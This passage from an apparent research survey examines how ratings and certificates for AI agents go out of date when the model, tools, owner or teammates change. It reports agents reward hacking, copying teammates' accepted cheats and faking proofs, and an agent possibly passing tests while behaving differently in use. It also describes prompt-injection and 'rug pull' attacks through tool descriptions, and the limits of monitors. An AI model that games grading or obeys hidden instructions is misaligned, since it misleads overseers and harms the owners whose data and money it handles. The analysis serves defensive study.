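In the ten communities with the most subscribers, upvotes outnumbered downvotes by more than 100 to 1. When nearly every vote is positive, a post's total mostly reflects how much attention it got. The most upvoted post, "A Message from Shellraiser", was written like a coronation speech, and several others near the top promoted cryptocurrencies. Highly upvoted posts often had many downvotes as well. The votes did carry some information, because agents consistently downvoted posts that openly asked for unsafe actions.

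Jiang and colleagues suspect that someone inflated the subscriber count of at least one community, Swarm. It had many subscribers but no real posting activity, though its creator may have abandoned it. Automated activity distorted other numbers more clearly. One agent posted 4,535 nearly identical messages less than ten seconds apart, about a tenth of all posts in the study. On 30 January, agents created 6,985 communities in a single hour.

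The researchers recorded who wrote each post but not who voted for it, so their data can't show whether agents with the same principal voted for one another, or how much of the praise came from a few accounts. The data also cover a very short period, with most of the activity in the last two days, so voting may have changed once activity stabilized.

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a program that gives an agent access to its owner's computer. Users write and share add-ons for OpenClaw, called skills. Jiang and colleagues note that skills often run without isolation from the rest of the computer, so a malicious one can install a back door. An inflated download count for a skill could do more harm than a false rating in ERC-8004, because an agent that trusted the count would run a stranger's code on its owner's computer.

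## What changes in an agent after it has been endorsed

Even a genuine rating from a customer describes the agent only as it was on the day of the job. Since then, its owner may have changed its model, connected it to new tools or sold it. The agent may also have joined a team of other agents or taken on harder work. Researchers have measured how much some of these changes affect an agent's behavior, but a public record shows only a few of the changes.

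### A new model under the same name

Many agents run on a language model rented from a provider, and either the agent's owner or the provider can replace that model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the provider did so. Before these Google researchers began their main tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An agent whose owner kept requesting 3.5 Flash would have had a different model without any change to its own code.

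Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answers every question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers. A stricter score is the chance of getting 16 correct answers when drawing four of the six answers to each question in a family at random.

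One wrong answer can lower the strict score sharply. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, its strict score for that family is 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers from six leave out the wrong one. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the strict score.

Successive versions of the same model often differ more on the strict score than on the usual one:

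| Model | Versions | Single answers right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 6 and 6.2 | 96.8% and 97.8% | 83.4% and 92.4% |
| GPT Sol | 6.1 and 6.2 | 96.1% and 97.3% | 79.1% and 86.9% |
| Claude Fable | 5.1 and 5.2 | 85.7% and 93.4% | 49.7% and 73.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 3.6 and 3.8 | 83.8% and 87.1% | 44.7% and 56.8% |

The newer version did better in all four cases, so an old rating would have understated the quality of an updated agent. Buyers are at risk when an owner switches to a cheaper model. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's small, fast models, got 74.8% of single answers right and had a strict score of 25.6%.

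An owner can also change how an agent works without changing the model. Most current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering, and a lower setting usually saves money. Lowering it from high to minimal cut the strict score of Gemini 3.6 Flash from 44.7% to 8.0%. The setting can also change which of two versions scores higher. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points and fell to about 81%, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18 points and fell to 74% or less. Scores in this range have margins of error of six or seven points, so the reversal may be partly chance, but an owner who runs an agent at low effort can't assume that the newer version is better.

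Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools, on questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their percentages don't apply to translations or other ordinary jobs. They measured the differences between versions and settings, but we can only guess how much a customer would notice.

ERC-8004 feedback records have no field for the model version or the effort setting. The agent's registration file can give a version number for each service, but the owner chooses the number and doesn't have to change it when the model changes. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, the blockchain keeps every file address an agent has used, so a reader can see when the owner pointed the agent to a new file. But if the file is on an ordinary web server, the owner can rewrite it at the same address without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found such addresses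 for 27% of agents on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, 81% of agents keep the whole file in the blockchain record, where every edit is visible.

### Tools that change after approval

Agents often use tools that belong to someone else. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a written description of what it does and how to use it. The agent's model receives this description as input.

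The description can also contain instructions that have nothing to do with the tool, as Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated with the coding agent Cursor. In one experiment, the description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers made the agent read private files and pass their contents to the tool's operator. In another, a malicious tool's description made the agent send emails to an attacker, although the user had named a different recipient and the email tool itself was trustworthy.

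A user who reads a tool's description before approving the tool may still be at risk, because the operator can edit the description afterwards. Invariant Labs call this a *rug pull*. The description is stored on the operator's server, and the agent loads the new version. Some programs ask for approval only when the user installs the tool. Since the new description can affect how the agent uses its other tools, the malicious tool may never appear in the log of actions that the user sees.

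If the description of a tool changes after an agent that uses it has been endorsed, the agent still has the same owner, model, instructions and past ratings. Checking the agent's own software would reveal nothing wrong. ERC-8004's longer feedback report lets a customer name an MCP tool, but it has no standard field for recording the wording of the tool's description at the time.

The experiments show that a harmful description can take over an agent, but they used descriptions that were harmful from the start. According to the security vendor PolicyLayer, Invariant Labs has also demonstrated a working attack in which a harmless description is later replaced with a harmful one. As of April 2026, PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim of such a switch in real use, and nobody seems to know how common the attack is.

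### A new owner

When an owner sells an ERC-8004 identity, the buyer also gets its ratings. This is because Ethereum's specification records feedback under the agent's ID number rather than its owner's address, and includes no step that clears or marks old feedback after a transfer. The old praise would disappear only if every past customer learned of the sale and withdrew a review that was true when they wrote it.

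According to Quicknode, the designers allowed such transfers deliberately. They rejected non-transferable identities because a team may hand an agent to another team, or a company may buy one that is already in use. The old ratings are still useful if the model, tools and staff stay the same, but the contract cannot detect whether they have changed. A hostile buyer can immediately replace the name and list of services, and can act as the agent after authorising a new wallet.

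These steps all leave entries on the blockchain, so ownership is the best documented of the changes in this section. But many recorded transfers aren't sales. Xiong and colleagues found that one platform, Execution Market, had passed 125 of its 194 identities to 40 other addresses, apparently to deliver them to users. An owner may also be moving an identity to a safer wallet. Sales can also go unrecorded, because a seller can hand over the wallet's private key, or sell the company that holds it, without a transfer appearing in the registry.

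Under a documented rule, an agent keeps its ratings after it is sold. The claim that agents get worse after a sale is an inference, mainly from economic models such as Tadelis's, in which some buyers of good names are bad sellers. A direct test would compare an agent's work before and after a real sale.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, lets an owner link an agent's registrations on several networks to one main identity. Praise from a linked registration counts only while the link is active. Penalties stay with the main identity even after the link is removed, so an owner can't shed a bad record by unlinking it. The proposal doesn't help a buyer judge whether praise from an active link still describes the agent.

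### Different teammates

An agent may also behave differently because of the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could cheat on programming jobs by *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

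Each agent could run a few tests on its code before submitting it. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. For example, the test might require 7 for an input whose right answer was 6. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem. A dishonest agent could add a line that returned 7 for that input alone, which the instructions explicitly prohibited.

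Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those agents saw whatever their teammates happened to do, and some problems may tempt every agent more than others. To rule this out, Vaid planted cheats in the shared file and varied what else the agents saw. These results for gpt-5.6-luna come from several of the experiments:

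| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| No other agents' work, but a sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

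Comparing the cheating rates of 7% and 94% overstates the teammates' influence, because one sentence about how acceptance worked raised the rate to 44% even when no teammates' work was visible. The planted cheats still had a large effect. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

Even an accurate record of an agent's work alone may be of little use to a buyer in predicting how it will behave in a team. Suppose an agent has done 100 of these jobs alone and cheated on 7. If it joins a team that has already had a cheat accepted, it may cheat on more than 90 of the next 100. Because the automatic check accepts the cheats and rejects the honest work, a customer who relied on it could see the agent's success rate rise as the agent became less trustworthy. This applies only where the grading is faulty, and Vaid didn't measure how often that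 happens in real work.

The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An endorsement of one version may therefore not hold for the next, whether the agent works alone or in a team.

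Most of the influence seems to end with the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty shared file, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An agent that has seen an accepted cheat may therefore recover when its owner restarts it, if the restart clears what it saw. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

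Some agents keep a memory that survives a restart. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. This resembles Vaid's accepted cheats, but there was no comparison group.

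Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board, and points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their later behaviour may therefore reflect what they were like beforehand, as well as what they read.

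Vaid avoids this problem by choosing what the agents see. But the agents were separate sessions of the same models, and none had a reputation at stake. Vaid measured how teammates change a model's behaviour, and they would probably change an endorsed agent built on that model in similar ways. ERC-8004 records have no standard field for an agent's teammates, so a buyer can't see whether an agent earned its ratings alone.

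### Harder work than the record covers

An agent doesn't have to change at all for its endorsement to mislead. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Every rating may be honest. The following figures are made up:

| | Success on easy jobs | Success on hard jobs | Jobs accepted | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translator | 99% | 60% | 95 easy, 5 hard | 97% |
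| Second translator | 99% | 85% | 50 easy, 50 hard | 92% |

The second translator is at least as good at everything, but the first has the better score. If the pump firm chooses by score and gives its safety warnings to the first translator, the chance of a bad translation is 40% instead of 15%. The first translator may not have planned this. Perhaps it specialises in menus, or a marketplace sends it the easy jobs.

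Separate scores for easy and hard jobs would solve the problem, but somebody has to decide which jobs are hard. An owner who supplies that label can report an easy job, such as translating a menu, as a hard one, such as translating a legal contract. Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single score with a collection of signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. The issuers would need good reputations of their own. They also separate reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which is a threshold that each buyer sets for each task, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of what a dangerous job requires.

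They argue for their warning but give no measurements of real agents choosing easy work. The test by Kelly and colleagues does show how unevenly one model can perform. Gemini 4 Carbon had a strict score of 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 69.9% on questions about images. A model's performance can differ even between close variants of a question. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a family of four questions, it usually made mistakes on only one and answered the other three correctly every time.

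### From summaries to payments

Suppose the pump firm has an agent that summarises suppliers' letters and contracts and has 400 honest ratings averaging 96 out of 100. The firm is pleased, so it connects the agent to a bank account and asks it to pay 200 invoices a month. The model and owner haven't changed, and the old ratings are still accurate for summaries.

Payments require other abilities, because the agent now has to read amounts and account numbers from scanned invoices, get every one right, and ignore any instructions a fraudster has hidden in the text. A hidden instruction that could previously spoil a summary could now move money. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this as the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its legitimate permissions.

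The agent may also see the account balance while it works. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) found that training a model by rewarding it for results, known as reinforcement learning, can make it pursue a visible balance or score at the expense of its real task. The habit carried over to kinds of work that weren't in the training. An agent that only wrote summaries would have had no balance to pursue, so its ratings couldn't have revealed the habit.

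Each of these worries combines a measurement with an inference:

| Risk | What researchers measured | What the firm would have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The top nine models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on text and 64% to 89% on questions with images (Kelly and colleagues) | That this agent will misread scanned invoices |
| Inconsistency | The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single answers, but averaged 86% when 16 in a row had to be right (Kelly and colleagues) | That its payments will fail in a similar pattern |
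| Hidden instructions | A tool's description made an agent email the wrong person (Invariant Labs) | That text in an invoice could make this agent pay the wrong account |
| Pursuing the balance | Training can teach a model to do this (Che and Wu) | That this agent's model had such training |

Nobody in these studies took an agent with good ratings for summaries and measured its payments. The firm can still work out what a given error rate would mean. If the agent gets 3% of invoices wrong, it will make about six wrong payments a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is

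0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

A 3% error rate might be fine for summaries, because a reader can notice that something is missing and check the original. The same rate is riskier for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone checks.

However, the errors may not be independent. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' test had a strict score of 86%, but would have scored about 60% if their errors had been independent. The score was higher because mistakes clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. The payment agent might likewise misread one supplier's invoices every month and handle all the others correctly. If that supplier sends six of the 200 invoices, a random check of ten has a 73% chance of missing all six.

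For work like this, Tomašev and colleagues consider a standing credential insufficient, no matter how good the agent's reputation is. They would grant access only for the duration of the current task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The firm could treat the old ratings as a reason to let the agent prepare each payment, but still have an employee compare the account number with the supplier's usual one before releasing the money.

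### Following a certificate over time

Most of these experiments compare models, settings or groups of agents at about the same time. To learn how fast endorsements go out of date, researchers would have to endorse particular agents and keep testing them, and few have done so. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) come close with simulated agents, but they certified whether two agents meant the same thing by a word, which is narrower than whether an agent does good work.

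In their method, both agents look at the same series of events and judge whether a word applies to each. The word gets a certificate if the agents rarely contradict each other. To allow for luck, the method calculates an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction, and the certificate requires this limit to be at most 5%. If the agents agree on all *k* events where both give a definite answer, the limit at 95% confidence is

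2.71 / (k + 2.71),

so even two agents that never disagree need at least 52 such events to certify one word. After that, the agents use only certified words for decisions that matter.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested this with six colour words over 50 periods, and in period 10 changed what one agent meant by a word. When they left the old certificates in place, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. That average is still below the 5% limit, so someone watching only the average could miss the problem. The agents had 4.4 certified words on average, so if they used them equally often and only one had changed, disagreement on that word would have risen to about 13%.

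When the simulated agents repeated the test on new events, the changed word lost its certificate and disagreement returned to about 2%. The agents then had an average of 3.5 certified words left. Agreeing on a shared meaning for the lost word brought the average back to 4.0.

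## Credentials that expire or are tied to one version of an agent

An agent keeps its ERC-8004 ratings when its model, tools or owner changes. Several research groups have designed credentials that stop working when the agent changes. Suppose a testing company certifies an agent to translate German into Portuguese. The certificate could name the model, instructions and tools it tested, and expire after 90 days. The company could also withdraw the certificate early by adding it to a public list. A buyer like the pump firm would then have to check the agent's software, the expiry date and the list, and decide whether to believe the testing company.

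### What the credential names

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a certificate that names the agent's model and every tool it can use. The certificate stores the tool list as a hash, or fingerprint. At each request, the checker computes the fingerprint of the agent's current tools and refuses access unless it matches the one in the certificate. A coding agent that acquires a web browser therefore loses access until someone re-authorises it.

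The fingerprint reveals changes only to what it covers. For open-source tools, Zhou includes the code. For closed ones, the fingerprint covers only the public description, such as the name, version and interface, so an operator can rewrite the code without changing the fingerprint. Zhou also leaves out the agent's memory because it changes with every conversation, so an agent that had saved a way to cheat in its memory would keep a valid certificate. The fingerprint in *Anumati* (2026) also covers the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and settings such as how random the model's output is.

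*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) limits the certificate to a task by adding the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules it must follow and how independently it may act. A bank's compliance agent, for example, might be allowed to report suspicious payments but not to approve loans. The certificate also includes the tests and their results. An agent that passes at least 95% of the tests is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's permission, and one that passes less than 80% may not run.

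Tuan and Sanyal also require the certificate to expire, and to become invalid after any change to the code, the model or the formal business description used to generate the tests. They present these rules as design requirements and did not validate them. Their pilot study examined the tests instead. They also require the tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but their best method covered only 48% of a 125-item checklist. The software that would block an uncertified agent is also only a proposal.

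### Expiry dates and withdrawal

An expiry date limits the damage from a change to the agent that nobody notices. If such a change is equally likely on any day of a 90-day certificate, the certificate will be wrong for an average of 45 days before it expires. An agent that does 50 jobs a week would do about 320 jobs in that time.

Permissions to act can expire much sooner. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses tokens that last five minutes. The issuer withdraws a token by refusing to renew it, but every renewal adds a delay. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, argues that time limits suit fast agents badly and suggests limiting the number of uses. An agent that makes 200 bookings a minute could make 1,000 on a five-minute token, but only ten on a token limited to ten uses. *Intent-Governed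 Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes also ending a permission once the agent has completed the action it was for.

Renewing a token every five minutes confirms that the issuer still permits the agent to act, but it doesn't re-test the agent's translations. Tests cost too much to repeat that often, so a certificate of competence has to last longer, and the issuer needs a way to withdraw it early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists changes to the prompt, model or tools among the reasons for early withdrawal.

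Revoking a credential protects only buyers who check whether it has been revoked. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a valid signature and date don't show whether the issuer has since revoked the credential. It proposes that buyers check when they rely on the credential, for example before a payment, and set a maximum age for the answer. *OpenAgenet* (2026) adds that a revocation notice may pass through several registries and stored copies, so each answer should give its source and time. If there are three copies, each updated hourly from the one before, a buyer may see a status that is three hours old.

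The buyer also needs a rule for when the list is unavailable. The service that Kroehl describes refuses the action. This is safer, but it means an outage stops honest agents too. A buyer can also ignore the list, and no design that leaves the final decision to the buyer can prevent that.

Even promptly withdrawing a credential may not stop work that has already started. Suppose the pump firm cancels its payment agent's credential after the agent has scheduled a transfer. The bank may still send the money, because it checked the credential when it accepted the job. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, simulated this kind of delayed action. The action still went through in the three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority, but not in the four runs where the receiving service also blocked anything that relied on the old authority.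 The pump firm would therefore need the bank's cooperation as well as a withdrawal list.

### Checking the software before the agent runs

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines several of these checks. Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents. When a request arrives, ATI checks that the sender has the right key and that its certificate comes from a recognised organisation and hasn't expired or been revoked. It then compares the receiving agent's model, tool and system prompt hash with the approved values. If any differs, the agent doesn't run.

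The researchers tried 14 attacks on agents using five models, all small or fairly old, with five wordings and three repeats of each. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned one | 79% | 100% |
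| Using an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Some of the figures behind those percentages are assumptions about how the checks would behave, but the share rose similarly, from 40% to 80%, for the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain ran at every stage. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks added less than a fifth of a millisecond per request.

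The perfect scores for detecting replaced software are less impressive than they look, because a program that compares the model's name with an approved name will always detect a different name. The test doesn't show what happens when the name stays the same, as it did when Google sent requests for one Gemini model to its successor. ATI also identifies the tool by its module and function names, so new code under the old names would probably pass.

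The last two rows show the limits of checking an agent's software, since an agent that obeys a hidden instruction is still running the approved model, tools and prompt. ATI logs requests that combine private data from two offices but doesn't block them, because an honest task can produce exactly the same requests.

ATI checks the software only once, when a request first enters the group of organisations. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI does not repeat the check for agents the request reaches later. If a certified translator passed the safety page to a second agent with a replaced model, ATI would not detect the replacement. Zhou proves that if nobody can verify one agent in the middle of a chain, nobody can trace the work of any later agent back to a trusted start, even if each later agent passes its own check. A complete chain of checks would therefore have to include every agent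 that handles the manual.

The checks also depend on an honest report from the computer that runs the agent. ATI's released software lets an organisation check a caller's model, tools and prompt, but the caller's own computer supplies the report, and the experiments didn't test this feature. *VET Your Agent* (2025) warns that a malicious host can substitute programs or forge outputs. Sealed hardware can produce a more reliable fingerprint of the code, but a buyer learns little from it if the code is secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how an auditor's findings about the code can be tied to its fingerprint while the code stays private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* (2026) attaches to each response fresh evidence that a known safety filter ran, though the filter may still miss a mistranslation.

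Zhou proposes a check that needs no special hardware, in which a verifier reruns the declared model on the same input and compares the outputs. This works best for models whose outputs vary little between runs. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical text, nine models ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at only 0.10 because prose varies so much. But outputs from different providers' models averaged 0.114, which is above that mark, although Zhou describes it as well below. On this measure alone, an owner could often swap a translator's model without detection. Zhou adds three other similarity measures to make the test stricter.

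### Checking what the agent does

AEGIS, which Li, Niu and colleagues present in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), monitors an agent's actions instead of its software. They built it for shared supercomputers, where a hidden instruction in a data file might make an authorised agent send research data to an attacker. Before a job starts, AEGIS receives a profile of what the job requires, including the files, tools and network addresses the agent may use and how much data it may send. It records the agent's actions and compares them with the profile every second. Depending on how serious a violation is, it can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, pause the job or end it.

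In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected each of the four attacks in all three trials, typically half a second after the attack began. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. AEGIS raised no false alarms in a separate set of 42 harmless actions.

However, Li and colleagues had designed specific protections against these four attacks. When they removed one of the four checks, the matching attack got through, and when they removed all four, AEGIS detected nothing. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle an attack the researchers hadn't anticipated. AEGIS also depends on a correct profile and a trustworthy operating system and job scheduler. Even then, a translator could read the right file, use the right tools and write a dangerous sentence without violating its profile.

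*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes checking each important action before it happens. Several independent evaluators examine a structured case for the action, and if they approve, the agent gets authority for that action alone, for a limited time. This would suit the pump firm's payments better than its translations, because an evaluator can compare an account number with a supplier's records.

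Only some of these designs have faced an attacker, and in those cases the researchers wrote the attacks themselves:

| Design | What the researchers tested | Included attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| ATI (Nguyen and Husain) | 14 attacks in simulated organisations | Yes |
| AEGIS (Li and colleagues) | Four attacks on a real machine | Yes |
| Tool-bound certificates (Zhou) | Seven attacks on groups of 5 to 20 agents, plus smaller software tests | Yes |
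| Complete withdrawal (Zhu and Wang) | Simulated delays, restarts and leftover jobs | No, only failures of timing and coordination |
| Certified words (Schoenegger and colleagues) | A simulated change in one word's meaning | No |
| Trust certificate (Tuan and Sanyal) | How well the generated tests cover regulations and find planted faults | No attack on the certificate |
| MolTrust (Kroehl) | A live service with dozens of agents | Not under adversarial load |

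### Re-testing on a schedule

The certificates for words that Schoenegger and colleagues tested rely on a schedule, so nobody has to notice a change first. Each re-test applies the original rule to fresh events, so the upper limit on the true rate of contradiction must again be at most 5%. At 95% confidence, for example:

| Comparisons | Contradictions | Observed rate | Upper limit | Certificate |
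|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.4% | Kept |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 5.9% | Withdrawn |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.4% | Kept |

A word also loses its certificate if both agents too rarely give a definite answer about the same event. In the simulations, both had to do so in at least 10% of the events where either did. Schoenegger and colleagues don't specify the interval because it depends on how quickly the agents change. They also assume that agents answer the tests honestly. An agent that recognised a test could give the approved answers and then use the word differently in its work.

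Testing whether an agent does good work follows the same logic. If an agent fails a share *p* of its jobs, and the jobs are independent, its chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs enough trials that an agent failing exactly 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the agent needs 299 clean trials, or about 300. If any update invalidates the certificate, it needs another 299 after every release:

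| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials per release | Per year with monthly releases | Per year with weekly releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 708 | 3,068 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 | 15,548 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 | 155,740 |

Schoenegger and colleagues use an approximate formula, so they require only 52 clean comparisons for the 5% limit instead of 59. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 6.9% chance of passing all 52, so the true confidence is about 93%.

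Each separately certified skill needs its own trials. If a bilingual reader charges $5 to check a short translation, certifying one language pair costs about $1,500 per release, or nearly $78,000 a year with weekly releases. If a program could check the same number of answers for two cents each, the yearly cost would be about $311. Frequent re-testing is therefore realistic for work that software can check, but expensive for work that a skilled person must check.

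Using real jobs instead of special tests would save money but take too long. An agent that does 50 jobs a week would need six weeks to complete 299 of them, and by then its owner would have released six newer versions.

A test that requires 299 trials without a failure also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of jobs, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% passes 74% of the time. The tester could allow one failure, but would then need 473 trials for the same confidence. If an owner can repeat the test until the agent passes, an agent that fails 1% of jobs has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, so the issuer should publish the failed attempts too.

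The trials must also resemble the jobs that follow. Tuan and Sanyal describe a bank's screening agent that handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches on a UN sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Screening 300 more customers with English names would not have revealed the fault.

A quick first check could reduce the number of full tests. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes one for agents that choose from a changing set of tools. After the set changes, a search shows whether the agent still finds suitable tools for a fixed list of requests. The agent gets a full test only if the results differ greatly from those before the change.

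Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tested another shortcut on small programs that choose which parts of a screenshot a model sees before it clicks. Running such a program in full on a new model takes two to four requests per task. The shortcut is to show the new model the old model's saved images, which takes one request. It led to decisions at least as good as those from methods that added a limited number of full runs. But no program clearly switched from helping to hurting, or the reverse, after either of the two model changes they studied, so the experiment can't show whether the shortcut would detect the kind of change that makes re-testing necessary.

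### Whether a small update should cancel an old record

If a certificate is tied to one exact version of an agent, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt cancels it and discards the evidence behind it. This could also discourage owners from fixing security flaws promptly.

*Anumati* lets each relying party decide when to re-evaluate an agent. A bank could do so after any change, while a low-risk service could wait for a new version number. Waiting relies on the owner to change the number when an update matters. The past record stays linked to the owner's identity, so new copies of the agent inherit it, but it isn't treated as proof about the new version.

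Owners may not know how much a small update changes. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained models to change their answers on one subject or policy, and compared old and new answers to multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. Only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers fell within the intended area. After medical and legal updates to their two main models, accuracy outside that area changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. An agent's average score could therefore stay almost the same while the agent gets worse at work its owner never meant to change. For updates that retrain the model, this evidence favours tying credentials strictly to one version of an agent.

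Usama and Qadir also propose a way to keep part of the old record. Before training, the owner publishes a hash of the area the update should affect. A tester then runs the old and new models on ordinary requests outside that area and counts how often their decisions differ. Nobody has to know the right answers, so the test doesn't need the bilingual reader. EU and US regulators already accept some changes that a developer declares in advance, and this test could show whether a change stayed within its declared limits.

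Most of the updates they tried would have failed such a test. In the ones that passed, the new model was also trained to copy the old one's decisions on unrelated requests. The tester could then certify, using a few hundred to a few thousand requests, that no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed. The method works only for answers that are easy to compare, such as a choice between options. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model was unchanged, and no update passed. Translations like the pump firm's can also be worded in many acceptable ways, so they would probably cause similar trouble.

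### Whether the issuer can be trusted

All these certificates move some of the buyer's trust from the agent to whoever tests it. An agent's owner may pay or own the testing company, or choose a lenient one.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) suggests that issuers publish a signed record of a test that others can repeat, instead of just declaring an agent good. Suppose an issuer invents 10% of the results in a long record. A buyer that repeats 20 of the tests at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one invented result, provided that repeating an honestly reported test gives the same result. Public logs of every certificate would also help outsiders spot an issuer that fabricates results. A buyer that trusts no issuer can still test agents itself, but this is slower and costs more.

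According to the proposal, an owner and an issuer can still profit from collusion until buyers have seen enough bad work. An issuer can also publish genuine results from tests it chose because they were easy. Repeating those tests would confirm the results without revealing the bias.

Kroehl addresses the problem that a marketplace might not follow the admission rules it publishes. Under the proposed Combined Evidence Protocol, anyone could download the data behind a network-wide signal and repeat the calculation. That signal requires at least 101 qualified participants in at least four independent groups. No participant may hold more than 10% of the voting weight, no group may hold more than 33%, and 31 days must pass without a valid veto. So far the calculation runs only as a demonstration with lower thresholds, and parts of the full system don't exist yet.

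Repeating a calculation can expose a wrong total, but it can't show whether the underlying records are true. In MolTrust, both parties to a transaction sign its record, so forging a deal with somebody else's agent would require stealing a key. Kroehl, who runs the company, argues that this makes forgery difficult, but an owner with two agents already has both keys. MolTrust also checks for groups of agents with nearly the same endorsers and penalises agents with endorsements from fewer than three sectors. Kroehl says these thresholds have not been tested under attack.

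Some work is also hard for anyone to re-check, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* concedes that a certificate for such work again rests mainly on the issuer's authority. The pump firm's translation into Portuguese is an example.
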